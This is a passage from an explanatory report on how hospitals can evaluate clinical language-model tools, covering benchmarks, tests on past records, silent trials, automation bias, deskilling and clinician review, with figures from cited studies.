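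They tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, but focused on the tools and 20 notable recent models. The best system made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases, and the worst in 24.6%. A doctor who did nothing would have made such an error in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases.

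These percentages describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. Wu and colleagues caution that they are not rates of events in real clinics. The marking is strict, because an action that a plan only implies often counts as missing. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might well arrange without prompting. The cases are mostly puzzling outpatient problems of low urgency, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward or to a simple visit for a sore throat.

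Another benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), supports the finding about omissions. It scored omission and commission harm separately in six models, following an analysis plan registered in advance. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average commission harm was never above 0.61. A missing test is harder for the reviewing clinician to catch than a wrong dose on the screen, because the clinician has to think of the test unprompted.

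### Who marks the answers

Testing 24 systems on 1,100 cases and variants produces more than 26,000 plans, too many for a panel of doctors to read. Wu and colleagues therefore used language models to pick out the actions in each plan and match them to the experts' list. They checked the result against 1,410 judgments by three physicians. The automated method's agreement with the physicians was 0.80, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

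That is good evidence that the program applies the list as a doctor would, but it can't show that the list is right. The ratings come mainly from specialists at academic hospitals, and doctors elsewhere may reasonably practise differently.

Other benchmarks run a greater risk of a biased judge. In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 2,069 specialist-revised scenarios, without using any patient data. Scores dropped by 13.3% in high-risk scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, and a version of the same model was among the six tested and did comparatively well. MedGPT ranked first. It is made by Medlinker, the company listed first among the paper's affiliations. In *IatroBench*, Anthropic's Opus did the structured scoring and also had the lowest omission score. This doesn't prove bias, but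 a hospital comparing products should look for a judge that is unconnected to any of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a lenient judge can give false reassurance about fluent but wrong answers, and recommends that researchers publish the judge's instructions and common errors.

A hospital can use benchmark rankings to draw up a shortlist, but they are a weak basis for choosing between products near the top. The four clinical tools made the fewest severe errors on NOHARM, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among them. Doximity, which sells a clinical AI tool, nevertheless announced in July that it had outranked both a competitor and leading general-purpose models (Mullie, *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, 2026), and repeated the claim about general-purpose models in October (Phull,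 *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, 2026). However, a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper that Wu and colleagues cite found that general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on other medical benchmarks.

Developers may also train a model on published test cases, by accident or on purpose. Wu and colleagues keep 70% of their cases private for this reason. When they deliberately trained a model on the public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those and much lower on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed such a gap.

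### Past records

Even a good benchmark uses prepared cases, whereas a test on past records uses what a hospital or surgery has on file, including old entries, gaps and contradictions.

Normand and colleagues tested a language model on medication reviews, in which a clinician checks a patient's medicines for dangerous combinations, wrong doses and drugs that are no longer needed. They had access to the records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to run. The model received each patient's coded history in date order, without free-text notes, and had to identify problems and propose specific actions.

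Only 8,326 of the 200,000 patients in the test set met any of ten indicators of unsafe prescribing, so a random sample would have included few of them. The team chose 100 patients who met an indicator and 100 who didn't but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with their GP. They added 100 more who met no indicator, half of whom the model had flagged. After they dropped 23 patients for poor data, 277 remained.

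The records couldn't supply the right answers. Patients' medicines changed within three months about as often after reviews that had recorded a problem (30.8%) as after reviews that had recorded none (30.2%). So one experienced clinician, who had no part in developing the system, judged all 277 patients while able to see the model's output.

The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem (sensitivity 100%). It correctly did not flag 59 of the 71 patients without a problem (specificity 83.1%). But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and it also proposed the right action in only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 correctly unflagged patients, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

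Only 25 of the 178 failures involved wrong medical facts, such as the claim that a common heart medicine contained an opioid. The other 153 (86%) were failures of context. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. Another patient took 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets together to make up a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains. The model treated the second prescription as a mistake and advised stopping it, even though the model's instructions stated that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

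A clinician estimated how much harm these mistakes would cause if somebody acted on them without further review: none for 48.3%, mild for 43.5% and moderate for 7.5%. One mistake, a recommendation to stop a heart-rate drug at once, could have caused severe harm.

The perfect sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because the clinician saw the model's answer before reaching a verdict. Normand and colleagues estimated the effect of this by running the model ten times on each patient. The run that the clinician had seen agreed with the clinician about whether there was a problem in 95.7% of patients, but they calculated that a fresh run would agree in 87.8%. They attribute the difference to anchoring, the influence of a first suggestion on later judgment, and regard it as a minimum estimate of that influence. The results would also omit any problem that both the model and the clinician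 missed.

The sample also contained far more patients with problems than an ordinary GP surgery would see. In the study, 94.5% of the patients the model flagged had a problem. If only one patient in ten had a problem, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, then among 1,000 patients the model would flag the 100 with a problem and about 152 without one, so only about 40% of its flags would be right.

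Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and free-text notes might have prevented some. The instructions also pushed the model towards decisive action, which may have made it overconfident.

Models also need testing under local conditions. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six small open models on French-language records at Lausanne's university hospital, which wanted models it could run on its own limited hardware. The best model scored 99.8% at finding a planted fact. On a harder task, detecting information that could identify a patient, the best language model scored 0.34 out of 1, while an older type of model trained for the purpose scored 0.94. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of the translations by one medically specialised model. The test put no patients at risk and revealed differences that a hospital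 could hardly have predicted from exam scores.

A good result on past records shows that a tool can work with the kind of data a hospital keeps, but not that it will have the same data when a clinician makes a decision. A completed record may include a test result or diagnosis entered hours after the decision. Unless the researchers remove such entries, the model is tested with information it wouldn't have in actual use.

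### Silent running

Silent running avoids the hindsight of testing on past records because the tool processes data from current patients as they arrive. The hospital connects the tool to its live systems, and the software stores the output where the staff giving care can't see it. Researchers also call this a silent trial, shadow mode or shadow deployment.

*The silent trial* describes an older AI program that predicted whether infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on live cases. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the development data. After they corrected for these differences, the area under the curve rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

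A program that predicts length of stay ran silently at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital for six months in 2024, on 1,052 admissions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compares the program's stored predictions with how long the children actually stayed. A language model's treatment advice can't be checked against a recorded result in this way, so a silent run needs people to judge the advice.

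The nearest recent example with a language model is *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*. It compared a model's choice of initial antibiotics with the clinicians' choices in 493 admissions, judging both by preset rules for sensible prescribing. The model's choices fitted the rules better and included broad-spectrum drugs less often. The paper calls this a shadow-mode evaluation, but it used past admissions and names a live silent run as the next step. Researchers often use such terms loosely. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found wide variation in what researchers call silent trials and how they report them, and no formal guidance on running one.

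Each hospital therefore has to write its own plan. It should do so before the first case arrives, since people may be tempted to choose rules that fit the results once they have seen them.

The plan should fix what the hospital is testing, including the model version, the instructions, the sources the model searches and settings such as randomness. If the supplier updates the model partway through, the results will cover two different tools, with fewer cases for each. A hospital that runs the model on its own server, as the one in Brussels does, can prevent this. Others need the supplier to commit to leaving the model unchanged during the test. The team should also run at least some cases several times. In the NHS study, the output was highly consistent over ten runs for only 14.2% of patients, yet in most of the infectious-disease studies researchers asked each question once.

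Including every eligible patient over a set period is the safest choice for the main test, because nobody can then pick cases that suit the tool. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* points out that live cases reflect the true mix of patients and working conditions, and calls for separate checks on different groups of patients. Rare emergencies may not occur during the run, so the team can add past examples but should report those results separately. The software should answer when a clinician would ordinarily want the advice, and an answer that arrives too late should count as a failure.

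To avoid the anchoring in the NHS study, judges should write down their own plan before seeing anyone else's. They can then rate the tool's advice and the treating clinician's plan in the same format and in random order, without knowing which is which. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians similarly rated answers from three models mixed with one that a human researcher had prepared. Such blinding is rarely perfect, because length and writing style can reveal which answers came from a model, as *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* acknowledges. Asking the judges to guess each answer's source is an easy way to check how well the blinding worked.

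The pass mark should combine an error rate with a number of cases. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the tool's answers contain a severe error. In a test of 300 cases, the tool can make at most one severe error. Two would be only 0.7% of the cases, but a tool with a true error rate of 2% would make two or fewer about 6% of the time, which is above the 5% that the hospital allows. Even a test of 300 cases with no severe errors only rules out rates above about 1%, so a hospital that uses the tool 50,000 times a year could still see about 500 severe errors annually.

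If a reviewer during silent running reads a hidden warning about a danger that staff have missed, saying nothing could harm the patient. The plan should name a clinician who can decide when to step in, and the team should record each intervention, because that patient's care is no longer independent of the tool.

All of this is much easier before staff come to depend on a tool, as they had on the Epic sepsis alerts.

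### Why the effect on care stays unknown

A tool that passes a silent run works with live data and gives advice that meets the hospital's standard. But nobody acts on that advice during the run, so the patients' care doesn't change. *AI as an intervention* treats a clinical AI tool like any other intervention, so researchers have to measure its effect on patients prospectively, ideally in a randomised trial. On this view, a silent run is a safe way to see how the model behaves outside its training conditions.

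In a hypothetical silent run of 1,000 cases, judges find the tool's advice better than the clinician's plan in 80 cases, worse in 30 and equally good in the rest. The hospital's gain would depend on which advice its clinicians accepted, and a silent run does not measure that.

| What clinicians would do | Plans improved | Plans made worse | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all the advice | 80 | 30 | +50 |
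| Follow half of the better advice and a third of the worse | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Follow a quarter of the better advice and all of the worse | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The silent run is the same in all three rows. A tool that outperforms clinicians on average would still make their plans worse if they accepted its bad advice more readily than its good advice.

Wu and colleagues tested how doctors used a model on written cases, so no patient was at risk. Each of 101 US physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The plans were better when AI was available. But the physicians often left out the model's good suggestions, and they still scored below leading models working alone. Their own plans combined with all of GPT-5.4's recommendations would have scored higher than either the plans they actually wrote or the model's advice.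 A benchmark score for the model alone would have been a poor guide to how well these doctors did with it.

Clinicians' willingness to use a tool can also fade. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a four-week pilot in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The tool was integrated safely into the department's work, but clinicians used it less and less as the pilot went on.

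## Measuring misuse and over-reliance

Researchers can give clinicians written cases along with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, then count how often they follow the wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject or ignore the right advice (under-reliance). Researchers can learn little from written cases about other ways clinicians misuse a tool.

### Forms of misuse

Accepting a machine's wrong advice can harm a patient directly, and this problem predates language models. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have printed suggested diagnoses for decades. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultations, cites a study of readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm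 and prevent clots. Clinicians can also overlook a danger because the tool didn't flag it. Both mistakes can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

When clinicians ignore correct advice, the patient is still exposed to the mistake it would have prevented. False alarms are a common reason clinicians ignore advice, because people stop using a warning system that is usually wrong.

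Using a tool for tasks it wasn't intended for exposes patients to errors that nobody has tested for. For example, a hospital might test an assistant for drafting letters without giving it access to patients' medication records, but a nurse who asks it about a dose will still get an answer. Some employees of one academic medical centre used its secure chatbot outside its intended purpose.

Staff who paste patient notes into a public chatbot send them to a company that may have no contract with the hospital. Without one, the hospital can't control how long the company keeps the notes or who sees them, so the patient may lose privacy even if the chatbot's answer is excellent. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority reported that an employee of a GP practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. The scale of the problem is unknown because surveys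 of unapproved use count the staff who do it but not how many records they enter.

Clinicians who rely on a tool every day may also get worse at the task itself. Patients then suffer when the tool is unavailable, and the clinicians become less able to spot its mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reported that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. A claim or referral is only an allegation, and a handful of them can't show how often such harm occurs.

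### Planting known errors

To measure over-reliance, researchers take cases with known answers and prepare two versions of the advice for each, one correct and one with a plausible mistake. They randomly assign clinicians to see one version or the other, while another group works without advice. Assessors who don't know what advice each clinician saw then mark the decisions. Comparing each advised group's marks with those of the group without advice shows how much harm the wrong advice did and how much the right advice helped.

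Researchers can learn more by asking clinicians for an answer before and after they see the model's advice. They can then calculate how often clinicians whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one when the advice was right, and how often those whose first answer was right kept it when the advice was wrong. Ideally, both rates would be 100%. A clinician who follows every suggestion scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

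The best-known experiment of this kind involved mammograms rather than a language model. Dratsch and colleagues, whose work Sánchez reviews, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
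|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most expert group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers simulated the product and had it make far more mistakes than a real one would, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to being misled, but it can't be used to estimate how many cancers a screening service would misjudge.

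In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice under uncertainty.

A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An experiment that plants only false statements would not measure this effect, so the test advice should also include answers that leave out something important.

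*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference sources. Half the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

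Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

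These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the adjusted loss on the misleading cases was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to read the advice, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

The trial shows that a course in AI doesn't make physicians immune to a model's flawed advice. It had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

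Clinicians who have been misled by an AI may not notice. In a crossover study by Ong and colleagues, the same clinicians worked on difficult eye-disease cases both with and without a conversational AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) reports that with the AI they felt more confident and found the work less taxing, even when their answer changed from right to wrong or stayed wrong. Overall, their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy, and in about a third of cases it rose without justification.

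A clinician's trust in a tool is appropriate only if it rises and falls with the quality of the tool's advice. Hospitals can't test this by asking staff how they like the tool. The same problem weakens much of the research on trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 had measured users' trust, 41 of them primarily through self-reports.

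All these experiments differ from ordinary work in ways that could make over-reliance look milder or worse than it is. Participants who see frequent mistakes may be more careful than they would be in a clinic where mistakes are rare. But a clinician with a real patient has more reason to check and can go back and ask another question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks. It describes a simulation in which suggestions arrived during a spoken consultation, which also found signs of over-reliance. Researchers have also planted errors in drafted messages to patients, and studies in Nigerian and Kenyan clinics have tracked what health workers do with advice about real patients.

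### When good advice goes unused

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) is the usual evidence for under-reliance. The trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus GPT-4. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

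The physicians evidently failed to get most of what the model could offer, but the trial didn't measure why. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. The trial also used an old model, GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites newer reviews in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the gain varied widely, though, and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. Better models haven't removed the problem, since the physicians who used GPT-5.4 on the NOHARM cases also often left out its good suggestions.

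The way a tool presents its work seems to affect both errors. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the output of two kinds of model, one that only reasoned and one that also used tools and displayed the steps. With the reasoning-only model, physicians trusted a wrong output in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37. With the tool-using model, they trusted a wrong output in 49 cases and distrusted a right one in 5. Distrust of right outputs fell by more than 80%, but trust in wrong ones fell by only about a quarter. The study recorded which output physicians said they would rely on, and their behaviour with a patient could differ.

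### How accurate a tool must be to help

Whether a tool helps overall depends on how often it is right and on what clinicians do when it isn't. In this invented example, clinicians working alone make the right decision 80% of the time. With the tool, they are right in 95% of the cases where its advice is right and in 20% of those where it is wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the tool is right, the clinicians' accuracy with it is

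0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.75*p*.

Right advice raises the clinicians' accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 60, so each wrong answer cancels the benefit of four right ones. Advice therefore raises their overall accuracy above the unaided 80% only when more than 80% of it is right.

| How often the tool is right | Clinicians' accuracy with it | Change from working alone |
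|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.5% | −7.5 points |
| 80% | 80% | none |
| 90% | 87.5% | +7.5 points |
| 95% | 91.25% | +11.25 points |

A hospital could buy a tool that was right 90% of the time in testing and see a clear benefit, then lose that benefit entirely if accuracy fell to 80% on its own patients. Individual clinicians would have trouble noticing the drop, because each sees only a few of the mistakes.

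Reducing over-reliance lowers the accuracy the tool needs much more than increasing the uptake of correct advice does. If clinicians were right in 50% of the cases with wrong advice, instead of 20%, the tool would only have to be right two-thirds of the time. If they instead followed correct advice more reliably, and were right in 98% of those cases, the required accuracy would fall only to about 77%. The example treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the mistakes that wrong advice causes were twice as harmful as those that correct advice prevents, the tool would have to be right about 89% of the time.

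Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to repeat the calculation with real answers. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model tool that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts can be split by whether CORA was right:

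| Physicians' answers | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Correct afterwards | 90% | 34% |

Correct advice from CORA raised physicians' scores by about 16 points, and wrong advice lowered them by about 18. With effects of this size, CORA would help overall if it was right more than about 53% of the time, and it was right 87.5% of the time. Physicians therefore did much better with CORA than alone, but not as well as CORA by itself.

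The threshold is so much lower than in the invented example partly because the physicians also struggled with the questions that CORA got wrong, so its wrong advice had fewer chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. A tool is most dangerous when it fails on cases its users would have found easy, and its overall accuracy can't show whether it does. To find out, researchers need to record how clinicians perform on the same cases without the tool.

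### Loss of skill

Greengrass separates three risks to clinicians' skills, using terms he credits to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is the loss of an ability a clinician already has. Never-skilling occurs when a trainee doesn't develop an ability because a tool does the work through which people normally learn it. Mis-skilling means learning something false from a tool's mistakes.

Direct evidence of deskilling in clinical work comes mainly from one study. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

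The drop is large enough to worry about, but the AI may not have caused all of it. Nobody assigned the centres or patients at random, and patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Three months is also too short to show whether the change lasts. Sánchez regards the finding as an early signal, and his search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

The case that relying on language models weakens clinicians' skills rests on analogy. Greengrass cites an experiment in which high-school students did better at mathematics with unrestricted AI, then worse once they lost access. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) draws on the Polish study and research with the general public. He fears that psychologists who consult AI too early will stop forming their own hypotheses. AHRQ, the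 US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, raises a similar concern about ambient scribes. People remember what they compose better than what they read, so a clinician who only edits a note may remember less about the patient.

A hospital could test for this by having clinicians solve comparable cases without the tool, both before it arrives and at intervals afterwards. It would need a comparison group that hasn't yet received the tool, since skills can also change with staffing and workload. Greengrass proposes telling deskilling from never-skilling by how quickly clinicians improve with practice. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learn it, so a deskilled clinician should improve faster than one who never had the skill. Nobody has tested this prediction in clinicians.

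Some loss of skill may be acceptable if a tool is reliable and always available. The loss matters more when a hospital relies on the same clinicians to catch the tool's errors.

### The clinician in the loop as a safeguard

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in a *BMJ* analysis, *Clinician in the loop*, that this arrangement is flawed. They say it can't be relied on to protect patients and shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already at the limits of their time and attention.

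In one example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a cyst that looks harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the result, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it has to write a justification, reassure the patient and risk blame for a late diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. The doctor formally has the final say, but overriding the tool takes more work and carries more personal risk than accepting its result.

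The law may also add to the pressure on clinicians, whether they follow a recommendation or reject it. Sánchez points out that they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding a right one.

Even willing reviewers get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. AHRQ describes this as automation complacency, in which people monitor a highly reliable system poorly. It also notes that automation bias is strongest under time pressure and heavy workloads, the conditions hospitals buy these tools to relieve. A better model may therefore improve safety less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose an old model makes 30 serious errors in 1,000 answers and alert reviewers catch 80% of them, so six reach patients. A new model makes only ten, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch 30%, so seven reach patients.

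One argument for clinician review is that models still make mistakes a clinician could catch. Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested models on exams for eye specialists in *An updated analysis of large language model performance on ophthalmology speciality examinations*. According to Eyewire's *International study shows large language models now excel on ophthalmology specialty exams*, the models outperformed human benchmarks but were sometimes confidently wrong, and the team still advocates keeping a clinician in the loop.

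In the review by Strong and colleagues, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI favoured using AI. Many of the studies took place in controlled settings, and few measured patient outcomes. A Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, provides much stronger evidence. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

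The Swedish result may not carry over to language models, because the radiology software's output was easier to check. The software marked a spot on an image, and the radiologist could look at the spot. A model that proposes a diagnosis in a few fluent paragraphs gives the doctor much more to verify, and checking it properly may take nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this explanation.

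Clinicians who review a model's output may catch some kinds of error much more often than others. They may catch most wrong doses, for example, but very few missing tests. A hospital can plant errors of each kind and measure what share of them reviewers catch, instead of assuming that a clinician will notice. If reviewers miss too many errors of a dangerous kind, the hospital needs another check, such as a pharmacist or a fixed dosing rule in the software. Removing the clinician's review would leave all the model's errors in place and take away whatever protection the review provided.

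### Interfaces that prompt reflection

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke want to improve the review itself by training doctors in AI and adding prompts for reflection to the software. For their example of a program that predicts survival, they suggest a short checklist on which doctors would note which other clinical, psychosocial or environmental factors, and which expert opinions, they have consulted to support or challenge the estimate. The patient's version would show the estimate alongside an exercise in which patients circle the treatment goals that matter to them. The answers would also give researchers a record of how people use the tool.

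This is a form of nudging, which steers people towards a behaviour without taking away their choice. Some critics consider nudging manipulative. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke acknowledge this objection and think a wide range of people, not just developers, should decide which values a design promotes.

They would also adjust the workflow. A hospital could have a review board discuss the tool's output instead of leaving it to one doctor. It could also choose whether the team sees the estimate before or after deciding if the patient is a candidate for treatment.

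For such prompts, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke mostly cite studies from outside medicine, on political opinion, online debate and privacy settings. They say that few of these ideas had been tested in clinical trials. Later experiments with clinicians are relevant to several of them.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which making people decide before they saw the advice reduced over-reliance. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues worked this way, but when they had first been right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their answer about 35% of the time. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so the figure might have been higher without this step. The main drawback is the extra time, because the clinician does all the unaided work before getting any help. Greengrass would therefore invite doctors to write down their own thoughts first but not insist on it,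 and he would drop the step in emergencies such as a suspected stroke.

A tool can also display how uncertain it is. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 30 pharmacists as they checked whether pictures of pills matched the prescribed medicine. Each did 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. For half the pharmacists, the AI gave only its verdict, and for the others it also displayed a chart of how consistent its predictions were. Those who saw the chart spent longer looking at the original pictures. The extra time could be useful care or, as Tsai and colleagues warn, a burden, and it does not by itself show that the pharmacists made better decisions.

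Explanations of AI output have had mixed results. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 53 studies examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38, these features made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy, but 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't restore it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

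Citations should make answers easier to check, since a doctor can open the source. Chanda and colleagues went further by asking their physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. This is similar to the checklist Kostick-Quenet and Gerke propose.

When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and the apparent support was not randomly assigned. But they suggest that a checklist can backfire if it only asks what evidence the physician has consulted, because a physician who finds one supporting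 source may stop looking. Asking what would count against the advice might work better, and researchers could test the two versions against each other.

Any prompt can also make clinicians more suspicious of good advice. In the invented example above, suppose a prompt raises clinicians' accuracy from 20% to 50% when the advice is wrong but lowers it from 95% to 90% when the advice is right. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, it falls from 91.25% to 88%. The prompt raises overall accuracy only if the tool is right less than about 86% of the time.

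Prompts also take time. A 30-second checklist for each of 40 pieces of advice adds 20 minutes to a clinician's day, and people may soon tick the boxes without thinking. Reserving prompts for high-risk decisions, or for cases where the clinician's first answer differs from the tool's, would take much less time. A fair test would randomly assign clinicians to use the tool with or without the prompt, plant errors in the advice, and measure both decisions and time. It should also run long enough to show whether people still read the questions after a few weeks.

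### Patients as users

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to review the answer, and they must know which symptoms to mention. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever sources they would normally use.

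Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often gave the models incomplete information and didn't always accept correct suggestions.

The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, which would make such tests much cheaper, but the simulations did not predict where real people went wrong.

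## Choosing the outcome: chart review, bedside examination and laboratory results

Researchers who study a tool in a working clinic don't have the answer key that comes with written cases, so they must first decide what will count as better care. Two studies from early 2025 suggest that their findings can depend heavily on this choice. In Kenya, physicians who read clinicians' notes found fewer errors when a language model had checked the clinicians' work. In Nigeria, physicians who examined the patients themselves saw little or no improvement from similar advice.

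### Structure, process and outcome

Researchers usually sort measures of care into structure, process and outcome, following Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (2005), a reprint of a 1966 paper. Structure is the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications and how a clinic organises its work. Process is what clinicians do, from the questions they ask to the treatments they choose. Outcome is what happens to the patient.

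Structural measures, such as the number of Chinese hospitals that installed DeepSeek, are the easiest to collect, but their link to good care is often unclear.

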